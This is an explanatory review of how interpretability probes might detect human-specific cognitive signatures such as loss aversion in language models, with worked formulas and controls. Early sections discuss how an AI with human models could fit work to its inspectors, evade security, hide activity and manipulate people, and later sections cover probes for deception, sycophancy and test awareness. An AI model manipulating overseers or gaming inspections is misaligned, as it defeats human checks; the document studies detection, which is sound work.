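# Human-specific cognitive signatures as targets for interpretability probes

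## What rational-agent models leave out, and what a probe reads

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Researchers would like to find a model of human beings in that computation. Many networks have to predict what people will do or say next, and they can often do so by treating a person as an agent with goals. For example, someone who wants coffee walks to where the coffee is. This also works for a fox, a firm or a chess program. But people also behave in ways that their goals alone don't explain. They mind losing £10 more than they enjoy gaining £10, and they plan to start a diet on Monday and then don't. A human signature is a regular feature of human judgement, choice or language that a model of a rational agent does not predict. Finding such signatures inside a network is some evidence that it has learned about humans in particular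 as well as about agents.

### Why anyone wants to tell the two apart

The practical interest comes from AI safety. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar (then at DeepMind) and Scott Garrabrant (then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit) urged researchers to put more work into AI systems that contain no models of humans. One of their arguments is about checking a system's work. Suppose a very capable system designs the mass transit network for a new city, and people inspect the design before it is built. If the system has no model of what people approve of, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it has such a model, the inspection is no longer an independent check, because the system may have fitted the design to the inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who revises from past tests instead of the material.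 As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of what the student knows.

They also worry about bugs. A system with a good psychological model of people can more easily hide its activity, get past security and manipulate them. Human modelling, they write, is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a modest mistake in building a human model could produce manipulation. They don't present any of this as decisive, and they acknowledge that human models are hard to avoid. A transit system is for people to use, so even stating the task of designing one conveys information about people, and modelling humans may be the best way to do many jobs well.

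Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, took the other side in a discussion with Garrabrant. He mainly replied that avoiding human models also rules out human oversight of the system's thinking. When people judge a system's reasoning as well as its results, their judgements put a lot of information about humans into its training, and the system is likely to learn about its overseers in order to satisfy them. Shah thought such oversight could make systems much safer, and he doubted that any plausible route to success involved very little human modelling. He was still happy to see AI pushed towards physics and engineering ahead of sales and marketing.

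Garrabrant had come to state the worry differently. An overseer who can look inside a system might learn to distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people, but he thought it would be far harder to tell whether thinking about people was harmless or manipulative. This seems a better argument than the one about design space because it depends on what an overseer can detect, which researchers can try to measure.

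Whoever is right, a developer who claims that a system does not model humans needs a test. Evidence that the system models agents does not show that it models humans. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe networks that learned to predict agents purely from the behaviour of synthetic ones. These networks picked up goals, costs and, to some extent, false beliefs. In the discussion with Shah, Garrabrant called reasoning about agents in general "already scary, but not as scary". The test therefore has to look for something that agents in general lack, which requires an exact statement of what agents in general do.

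### The rational-agent baseline

The usual rational-agent baseline is an agent that maximises expected utility, discounts the future exponentially and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, possibly with random noise in its choices.

Utility is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act a is the average utility of its possible outcomes o, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the act:

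EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it gives an expected 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the rational walker takes it.

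A rational agent uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities when it gets new evidence. If the walker hears a forecast of dry weather, and such forecasts precede 30% of rainy days and 80% of dry ones, the new probability of rain is (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.36. Leaving the umbrella is now worth 6.4, so the walker leaves it.

Time enters through a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks utility by the same proportion for every period of delay. DellaVigna (2009), in *Psychology and Economics*, writes the standard model of economics in a single line, in which the agent picks the options x that maximise

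Σₜ δᵗ Σₛ p(sₜ) · U(xₜ | sₜ)

where p(sₜ) is the probability that the world is in state s at time t. The important consequence is consistency. Let δ be 0.9 per week, and offer the agent 10 units of utility today or 12 in a week. The later reward is worth 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 today, so the agent waits. Push both rewards back by ten weeks and both values shrink by the same factor, about 0.35, so the agent still prefers to wait. It never changes its mind merely because a date has come closer.

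Nobody chooses this cleanly, and most researchers who use the model add noise. In the commonest version, which they call Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an act grows with the exponential of its expected utility:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · U(a))

U(a) is the expected utility of the act. β runs from zero, where choice is completely random, to infinity, where the agent always picks the best option (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*). For the walker who has heard no forecast, the two acts differ by one unit of expected utility, so the probability of taking the umbrella is 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). That is 50% when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still treats this as the standard model of human choice for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes chatbots on people's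 comparisons between answers.

Adding noise doesn't make the baseline an accurate account of people, however. For any positive β, the better option remains the more frequent choice. A low β makes behaviour more erratic but doesn't push it in a particular direction, whereas human departures from rationality are systematic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring and misjudged probabilities as examples. The 2026 proposal on feedback lets β vary between comparisons, so that less reliable answers count for less. That may well produce a better reward model, but it reduces the weight of biased answers without describing the bias.

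There is good evidence that rational-agent models miss a substantial part of human choice. Ho and Griffiths report on a dataset of human choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. Given all the data, a neural network with no constraints on its form predicted people's choices better than every existing psychological theory, including expected utility. A mixture of the classic theories then predicted them as well as the network did. So psychologists had already described much of the structure that the rational-agent baseline misses, at least for gambles.

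### Six kinds of departure

Six families of human signature have enough theory behind them to be candidates for a probe.

- Loss aversion: people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss weighs more than an equal gain.
- Hyperbolic discounting: value falls steeply over the first stretch of delay and more gently afterwards, so people abandon patient plans when the moment arrives.
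- Emotion-driven choice: a passing emotion changes a decision it has no bearing on.
- Social norms: people give up something of their own to be fair, to keep to a rule or to punish somebody who broke one.
- Pragmatic language use: speakers mean more or other than their literal words, and listeners work out what, as when someone complains that a kettle cost a thousand dollars.
- Systematic errors of judgement: people overrate their own skill, read too much into small samples and otherwise miss what Bayes' rule prescribes, in predictable directions.

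DellaVigna's survey covers all of these except language, and sorts them by which part of the decision they affect. Loss aversion, impatience and concern for others alter preferences, errors of judgement alter beliefs, and emotions interfere with the choice itself.

Which behaviors depart from the rational-agent baseline is less clear than the list suggests. DellaVigna's standard agent cares only about its own payoffs, so any gift to charity counts as a departure. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected utility theory doesn't require selfishness, and an agent can value other people's welfare. The broader reading is safer for interpretability because it avoids treating plain altruism as human-specific.

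Some departures from the rational-agent baseline may also occur in agents other than humans. Ho and Griffiths review work on resource rationality, the idea that many heuristics are the best use of limited time and computing power. If that explains a given bias, other agents with similar limits might well share it. Pragmatic language raises a related problem, because its leading formal models treat a speaker as an agent who chooses words to achieve a goal, which is already close to the baseline.

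In the experiments Ho and Griffiths collect, adults, children and even infants interpret other people's actions roughly as if those people were maximising utility. Human writing about people presumably reflects some of this assumption, and a network trained on that writing could learn it. If so, failing to find human-specific signatures in a network would be only weak evidence that it has no model of people.

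### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. These numbers are unlabelled, but a pattern across many of them may correspond to something a person would recognise, even if no single number does.

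A linear probe looks for such a pattern. Take a property with two values, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. The researcher runs many labelled sentences through the network, records the activations h for each, and fits a vector of weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

comes out near 1 for sentences with the property and near 0 for those without. The function σ only squeezes the weighted sum into the range of a probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this form, with h recorded at the last token of each sentence, generally a punctuation mark, and a penalty that discourages large weights. For a longer passage a researcher can average the weighted sum over all the tokens, which is how *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its basic probe. And where the property is a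 quantity, such as how steeply a person discounts the future, ordinary linear regression on h takes the place of σ.

Probing does not change the network. The probe is simple so that its success reflects information already laid out in the activations rather than computation by the probe. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trace the method to Alain and Bengio, who used linear classifiers to predict image categories from the activations of two vision networks.

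What a probe finds is information that somebody could use, and the network may make no use of it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) makes this point about its own results: a model might arrange its activations by the difficulty of a question without drawing on that arrangement when it answers. Steering is the usual check. The researcher averages the activations over examples with the property (μ₊) and over examples without it (μ₋), takes the difference v = μ₊ − μ₋, and adds a multiple of it while the network is running:

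h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the network towards the property, and a negative α pushes it away. If behaviour changes as expected, the direction has a causal role.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, carried out both steps on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Before the model had written any reasoning, a linear probe predicted whether it would call an external tool. The probe scored above 0.90 on both models and both benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every case with a tool call ranks above every case without one. In one steering example, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With the tool-call direction added, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.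 At the strongest settings, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions in the models' reasoning mode, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether it pushed towards or away from a tool call. The result is persuasive because a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

A failed steering experiment is harder to interpret. Bajwa and Poesio compared directions from logistic regression and from the difference of averages in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better at detecting the property and the difference of averages was better at steering. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), the pattern reversed. The best layer for steering was sometimes well before the best layer for detection. So if steering along a probe's direction has no effect, the network may still use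 the property through a direction or layer that the researcher did not try.

Researchers have already used probes to read facts about people from a chatbot's activations. Chen and colleagues, whose work Bajwa and Poesio describe, built a dashboard that shows the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status the chatbot infers for its user, and lets the user change them. These attributes are a model of a human in one sense, but a network could store someone's age and still predict that person's choices with the rational-agent baseline, so a demographic label is not a human signature. A probe for loss aversion would have to detect how much more heavily the network predicts that person will weigh a loss than a gain.

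## How to turn a psychological effect into a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model has learned that people hate selling at a loss. The researcher gives the model a short text: "Mara paid £500 for her bicycle. A neighbour offers her £400 for it, which is the going rate." In a second version, she paid £300. A rational seller would ignore the purchase price, because that money is gone either way, but a loss-averse seller is more likely to refuse the offer if she paid £500.

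Turning a psychological effect into a finding about the model takes six steps. The researcher chooses an effect, writes pairs of texts that differ only in what triggers it, records the model's activations, trains a probe on them, tests the probe on new wordings and topics, and finally steers the model along the direction the probe found to see whether the model uses it. Many of the failures researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 came from problems in the texts, so the first two steps deserve more care than they usually get.

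### Choosing the effect

A good target meets five criteria.

1. It has a formula, or at least a graded prediction. "People dislike losses" predicts only that two texts will differ, and many unrelated things could make them differ. A formula also predicts how the difference should grow as the sums change.
2. It replicates strongly in humans. If psychologists can't reproduce an effect, a network trained on human behaviour had little to learn from, and a probe that finds the effect may be picking up textbook descriptions of it.
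3. The rational-agent baseline lacks it. This has to be true of the actual texts as well as of the effect in the abstract. A high purchase price is often evidence of a good bicycle, which would give even a rational seller a reason to hold out. That is why Mara's text mentions the going rate.
4. The researcher can vary it while the words stay nearly fixed.
5. It offers a test of causal use, meaning some choice or prediction that should change when the researcher steers the network.

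*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that a probe that separates true statements from false ones might instead be separating what experts widely believe from what they don't, because the two labels nearly coincide in the data. This is a reason to take the first criterion seriously. Mara's £100 loss is also a disappointment and a decrease in a number, so a probe might detect either of those instead of loss. A graded prediction rules out some of these alternatives, since plain subtraction weights a £100 shortfall and a £100 surplus equally, whereas loss aversion weights the shortfall more. Disappointment would be harder to exclude. Friedman and Duede think probes are too coarse for such distinctions and want researchers to test behaviour across many contexts as well.

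### Writing the pairs

A linear probe will use anything that separates the two labels, and in Mara's pair the purchase price still does, because it is higher in the loss version. The researcher can fix this by crossing several purchase prices with several offers. The grid then includes "paid £500, offered £400" and "paid £400, offered £500", which contain the same words but have opposite labels, so word counts can't tell them apart. It also includes texts with the same offer and different purchase prices, for which the baseline predicts that Mara will do the same thing.

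*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows that a probe trained without such a grid can learn format instead of purpose. Earlier researchers had trained probes to separate test questions from ordinary requests, hoping to detect whether a model recognises a test, but their test questions had rigid benchmark formats and their ordinary requests were casual. Devbunova trained a probe in this way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then had another model rewrite ordinary requests in benchmark format. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests and missed every test item that looked like conversation. After training on all four combinations of purpose and format, it mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and caught all the conversational test items. The evidence that this training fixes the problem is weaker than the evidence for the problem itself,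 because the conversational test items all came from one dialogue dataset and the retrained probe was tested on new items from the same four sources, so it may partly have learned to recognise the sources.

A similar problem arises when the examples for each label come from a different source. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the model Qwen3-14B to distinguish three kinds of reasoning, each represented by its own benchmark, and it was 100% accurate. They then removed from the activations whatever a linear model could predict from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33%, which is chance. Their conclusion that the probe had detected only format goes a little too far, because each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark. Removing information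 about the source therefore also removed information about the kind of reasoning, so we can't tell from this dataset which of the two the probe used.

### Recording activations and training the probe

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) carries out the whole procedure for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. The resulting directions sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model, found the main directions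 in which its activations varied, and removed them from the emotion directions.

Their best test of the result kept the wording of a sentence nearly the same and varied a number. In it, a user reports having taken some number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain, ranging from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion readings changed with the dose. Shared vocabulary is a poor explanation for this, since the directions came from stories and the test varied a number.

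The same order would work for loss aversion. The researcher could train a direction for good and bad outcomes on unrelated stories, then look for the predicted asymmetry in the grid of prices. A probe trained instead on values calculated from the loss-aversion formula may learn the asymmetry from its labels.

One pair of wordings, however carefully written, is not enough to build a probe from. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, combined six ways of presenting a prompt as a test with six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, while keeping the task the same. Two directions built from the same wordings but different tasks were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means identical). Directions built from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Depending on the wording, larger models seemed either better or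 worse at recognising tests, with the correlation between size and score across four models ranging from −0.99 to +0.94.

Adding wordings helped, while adding test items made little difference. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably takes about nine wordings, assuming the models differ as much as published results suggest. This matters for human signatures because the case for them rests on comparing networks.

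### Random labels, untrained networks and word counts

Even with good texts, a high score may reflect the probe's own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to label each word's part of speech. Their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words one at a time. They defined

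selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was slightly more accurate, but its score was much weaker evidence about the network. An equivalent control for Mara's texts would assign a random label to each seller's name or each object for sale.

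Researchers now tailor random-label controls to whatever the probe might exploit. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning would help the model answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes still outperformed this control.

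Control tasks can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe compared, although the other tests suggested the opposite. Activations contain the identity of each word, so some of the success on random labels may come from the activations rather than the probe.

A second control repeats the analysis on an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. It has learned nothing about anybody, so a signature found there is a false positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, applies this to BERT, an early language model. Probes for whether a film review was favourable beat guessing at every layer. The researchers then reset BERT's weights at random 100 times, trained a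 probe on each copy, and calculated

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (number of copies + 1)

They could not distinguish the real BERT from the random copies at any layer. The test takes little compute, since 20 copies are enough to get p below 0.05.

An untrained network can do this well because the words themselves carry information. In another of the paper's experiments, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from only the input embeddings, the numbers a model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them, and explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the later trained layers did significantly better than the random ones. A probing study should therefore report how much better the trained network does than the untrained one.

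A trained network that lacks the behaviour is a stricter comparison. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe that predicted which prompts would derail a 70-billion-parameter model, with an accuracy of up to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a one-billion-parameter model that never derailed, because the derailing prompts were themselves more ambiguous. More than half of the probe's apparent success above chance may therefore have come from the prompts. For human signatures, the corresponding comparison is a reference network whose training data the researcher knows to contain or to lack human behaviour. Arithmetic-GPT's training data, for example, consisted only of sums and so lacks it.

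The simplest control is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the word counts of each text and nothing from the network. On the dataset that Noël examined, such a classifier separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score of 0.993 out of 1, so a high probe score on that dataset means very little. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* reports a more encouraging result for probes meant to detect whether a prompt framed demographic details as relevant to a decision. On prompts from a different text generator, the probes scored 0.93 and the word-count classifier scored 0.82.

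### New wordings and new subjects

Transfer to a new dataset is the hardest of the ordinary tests, and probes often fail it. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests in seven models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the training datasets. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests outside the training data, they detected between 0% and 31%, depending on the model and the training set. Classifiers using only word counts had done nearly as well as the probes on the original data, which was a warning that the probes might not transfer.

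Lie-detection probes have had the same problem for longer. Bajwa and Poesio describe how early truth probes failed on negated sentences. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests later probes on data that separates telling the truth from complying with instructions. All but one scored below chance, and the exception gave inverted readings throughout, apparently because the probes had largely learned to detect compliance. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for a writer's language proficiency performed 38% worse on new collections of text, apparently because they had learned to detect the language and topic.

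In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), however, probes trained on one grammatical phenomenon usually worked on others. Accuracy was about 7% higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena when the probe read the end of the sentence, and 14% higher when it read the critical words. A probe for a human signature should meet a similar standard. For example, a loss-aversion probe trained on bicycles and money should also work on holidays, reputations and hours of free time, though somewhat less accurately.

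A probe sometimes fails to transfer because the representation has changed rather than disappeared. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that statements a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation may be represented as non-factual by the end, and the reverse. A probe could therefore work on short texts but give inverted readings late in a chat. Leask and Al Moubayed found that probes trained on a base model sometimes fail on its fine-tuned version partly because the representation has undergone a simple geometric transformation. Training a new probe on each network, with the same texts, is therefore safer than reusing one probe.

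### Whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe that passes all these tests still shows only that the information is present. Each layer adds its results to a shared stream of activations, and later layers use only what their weights respond to, so information can stay in the stream without affecting the answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on a model's final layer recovered the right answer to 74% of the questions the model had just answered wrongly, compared with about 2% by chance.

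Steering tests whether the model uses the representation a probe reads. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. They then steered the model with emotion directions on the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" direction raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated strongly with how well each emotion's reading had predicted the model's preferences before steering (r = 0.85).

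That experiment concerned the model's own choices. When a model attributes a signature to somebody else, the researcher should look at the model's predictions about that person. Steering towards "loss" should make the model expect Mara to refuse more often, but have little effect on whether it expects her to take an umbrella.

Steering needs controls too, because any large enough push changes the model's behavior. Sahoo and colleagues compared their reasoning directions with 20 random directions of equal size and got a p-value of 0.286, which by their formula means five of the random directions did at least as well as the real one.

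A direction that steers behaviour can still consist mostly of unused parts. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was told to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of simpler features, and ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by their influence on the model's answer. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common. Removing features high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Most of the flips were from "true" to "false", so the shared features affected the answer without making the model more honest.

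### When a probe finds nothing

Activations can also affect a model's answer when a probe can recover little from them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision network to count the objects in an image, then copied activations from one image's run into another's (activation patching). In the middle layers, copying one object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two, although a probe could recover little about the count from those activations. In the final layers, a probe could recover the count from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching them had no effect, so a researcher using only a probe would have picked the wrong layers.

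A linear probe can also miss information that the model encodes non-linearly. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict whether a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, would answer correctly. At the model's high reasoning setting, a linear probe scored 0.64 and a non-linear one 0.76. A probe can also fail because there are too few examples, it reads the wrong token, or the texts don't trigger the effect.

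A sensible precaution is to test the method first on a small network trained on simulated sellers whose loss aversion is known. If the method finds loss aversion there, a null result in another model is stronger evidence that loss aversion is absent, though a large language model may store it differently.

### What a positive reading is worth

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they infer a mental process from an active brain region, which they call reverse inference. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* sets it out with Bayes' rule, and the same formula works for networks. Let H mean that a network learned from human behaviour, and let F mean that the probe fires, or gives a positive reading. Then

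P(H | F) = P(F | H) · P(H) / [P(F | H) · P(H) + P(F | not H) · P(not H)]

All the numbers that follow are invented. Say a probe fires on 95% of networks trained on human behaviour and on 60% of other networks, and the researcher starts out 50% confident that a new network belongs to the first group. If the probe fires, confidence rises only to

0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.775 ≈ 61%

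If the probe fires on only 5% of the other networks, the same reading raises confidence to 0.475 / 0.500 = 95%. The probe is equally sensitive in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from fewer false positives. Accuracy on human-trained models alone therefore shows little about how reliable a positive reading is. Confidence also depends on the prior, and with a prior of 10%, a positive reading from the better probe raises it to only about 68%.

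The formula also shows that a negative reading may be weak evidence, because probes miss some cases. Suppose a probe fires on only half of human-trained networks and on 5% of the others. If the probability that a network is human-trained starts at 50%, a positive reading raises it to 91%, but a negative reading lowers it only to about 34%.

Several weak probes probably can't make up for the lack of a strong one, because their errors probably wouldn't be independent. Six probes with the 95% and 60% rates would raise a probability of 50% to 94% if all six fired and their errors were independent. But if the same researcher wrote all the texts in the same style, one flaw in the wording could set off all six.

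Measuring a probe's false-positive rate takes many reference networks. If a researcher tests 20 networks trained without human data and the probe fires on none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. If the false-positive rate is 14% and the probe fires on 95% of networks trained on human data, a positive reading would raise the probability that a network was trained on human data from 50% to about 87%.

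## Loss aversion

Many people turn down a coin flip that costs them $10 on heads and pays them $15 on tails, even though playing earns $2.50 on average. The usual explanation is loss aversion, meaning that the possible loss of $10 weighs more than the possible gain of $15. Although loss aversion has an exact and famous formula, it is not an easy target for a probe. Psychologists disagree about how large the effect is, and most of what researchers have found inside language models is general caution about risk, which a rational agent can have too.

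### Prospect theory

The formula comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. In this theory, the reference point from which people judge gains and losses is usually what they have now. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, write the value of a change x as

v(x) = x^α if x ≥ 0

v(x) = −λ · (−x)^β if x < 0

The exponents α and β are usually below 1, so the second $100 gained or lost matters less than the first. The loss-aversion coefficient λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, so a λ of 1 means no loss aversion.

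People in the theory also distort probabilities. Each probability p becomes a decision weight

w(p) = p^φ / (p^φ + (1 − p)^φ)^(1/φ)

with one φ for gains and another for losses. When φ is below 1, small probabilities count for too much and large ones for too little. The worth of a simple gamble is the sum of w(p) · v(x) over its outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates in 1992 were 0.88 for both exponents, 2.25 for λ, and 0.61 (gains) and 0.69 (losses) for φ. With those numbers, a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of 5.5%, and a 50% chance gets 42%.

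Loss aversion is easy to confuse with ordinary risk aversion, which comes from a curved utility function and is fully compatible with the rational-agent baseline. An agent for whom each extra dollar is worth a little less than the last will refuse some favourable bets. However, it won't refuse small ones unless it is very poor. Take an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth W, a common assumption in economics. It accepts the coin flip if

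½ ln(W + 15) + ½ ln(W − 10) > ln W

which simplifies to W > 30. Anybody with this utility function and more than $30 to their name should play. So when a person with ordinary savings refuses, this kind of risk aversion is a poor explanation, and loss aversion is a better one. (The person may also just distrust whoever is offering the bet.)

Under this formula, λ can be estimated only from choices that mix gains with losses. A choice between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10 involves no losses, so λ doesn't enter the calculation. In a choice between losing $5 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $10, λ multiplies the value of both options, so it can't change which is better. Several studies of language models use gambles that don't mix gains with losses.

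### How large the effect is in people

With linear values and undistorted probabilities, the coin flip is worth

½ · 15 − ½ · λ · 10 = 7.5 − 5λ

so a person refuses it only if λ exceeds 1.5. Whether a typical person does so depends on which estimate of λ is right.

The largest survey of the evidence, Brown, Imai and colleagues' *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Few features of study design affected the estimates much. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares this result with two reviews that found lower figures. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart estimated 1.31 from 17 studies of lotteries with gains and losses, and Neumann and Böckenholt estimated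 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model, from 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands.

The most serious challenge uses the large survey's data. Yechiam and Zeif kept only lotteries whose gains and losses were the same size and were not arranged in order, and λ fell to 1.07, which they could not distinguish from no loss aversion. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports this figure, and Eldad Yechiam worked on both papers.

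| Estimate | λ | Worth of the coin flip | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | −$3.75 | Refuse |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | −$2.30 | Refuse |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 1.31 | +$0.95 | Accept |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | +$2.15 | Accept |

The range of the lotteries could affect how loss averse people appear. Suppose an experiment offers gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20. A participant who is unsure how to value these bets might accept roughly the better half of them, and would then appear to have a λ of about 2. With gains and losses of up to $20 each, the same habit would give a λ of about 1. If many people behave like this, part of the measured loss aversion comes from the experimenter's choice of numbers. Even so, a low average λ for symmetrical lotteries doesn't show that nobody is loss averse, or that people aren't loss averse about houses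 and jobs.

Prospect theory's other parameters also shift the threshold. With the 1992 values for curvature and probability weighting, a person refuses the coin flip once λ exceeds about 1.32 instead of 1.5, which puts the third estimate in the table almost exactly at the point of indifference.

This is a practical problem for anyone training a probe, because the training texts need labels, and "people refuse this bet" is true on two of the estimates and false on the other two. A researcher could restrict the texts to bets on which the estimates agree. For example, all four imply that people accept a coin flip to lose $10 or win $25 and refuse one to lose $10 or win $10.50. But the second bet is so close to fair that even slight reluctance of any kind would produce a refusal, so it is a bad test of loss aversion. It seems better to train on individuals whose λ the researcher has chosen than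 to base the labels on an average person.

### Whether monkeys share it

If other animals are loss averse, the effect may not be a strictly human signature. The best-known evidence comes from *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos, 2006), in which capuchin monkeys learned to trade tokens for pieces of apple. In one experiment, one trader showed a single piece and handed it over, while the other showed two and handed over only one. The monkeys preferred the first trader, although both gave the same amount. In another experiment, both traders gave one or two pieces with equal probability, but one showed a single piece and sometimes added a second, while the other showed two and sometimes removed one. The monkeys preferred the trader who sometimes added a piece, as if they took the displayed amount as a reference point and disliked getting less.

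Silberberg and colleagues (2008), in *On Loss Aversion in Capuchin Monkeys*, noted that the traders also differed in how long the monkey had to wait for its food, and proposed that a preference for quicker food could explain the same choices. Their experiments on monkeys and people supported this explanation. The original team later found that capuchins took more risks when the traders presented payoffs as losses than when they presented them as gains. Prospect theory also predicts that pattern, but the curvature of the value function would produce it even without loss aversion (λ = 1), so the finding doesn't settle the dispute.

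This may matter less for a language model, because its training data contain a great deal of human behaviour and very little monkey behaviour. If it has learned about loss aversion, it has almost certainly learned about it from people. The monkey findings matter more because they suggest that loss aversion might arise without any human source. The logarithmic agent above refuses the coin flip when it has less than $30, because another loss or two would ruin it. An artificial agent that "dies" when it runs out of resources could learn to protect them for the same reason, and a probe might classify this as human loss aversion. Researchers have also reported signs of loss aversion in Arithmetic-GPT, which was trained only on arithmetic.

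### How models gamble

Language models' own bets show little loss aversion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) reports an experiment in which nine models chose between sure amounts and 50:50 gambles with stakes of £0.20 to £12. The fitted loss-aversion parameter λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. For the two models studied most closely, λ was small but reliably above 1, at 1.07 to 1.28 for kimi-k2.5, depending on how the choices were presented, and 1.005 to 1.04 for gpt-5-nano. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value.

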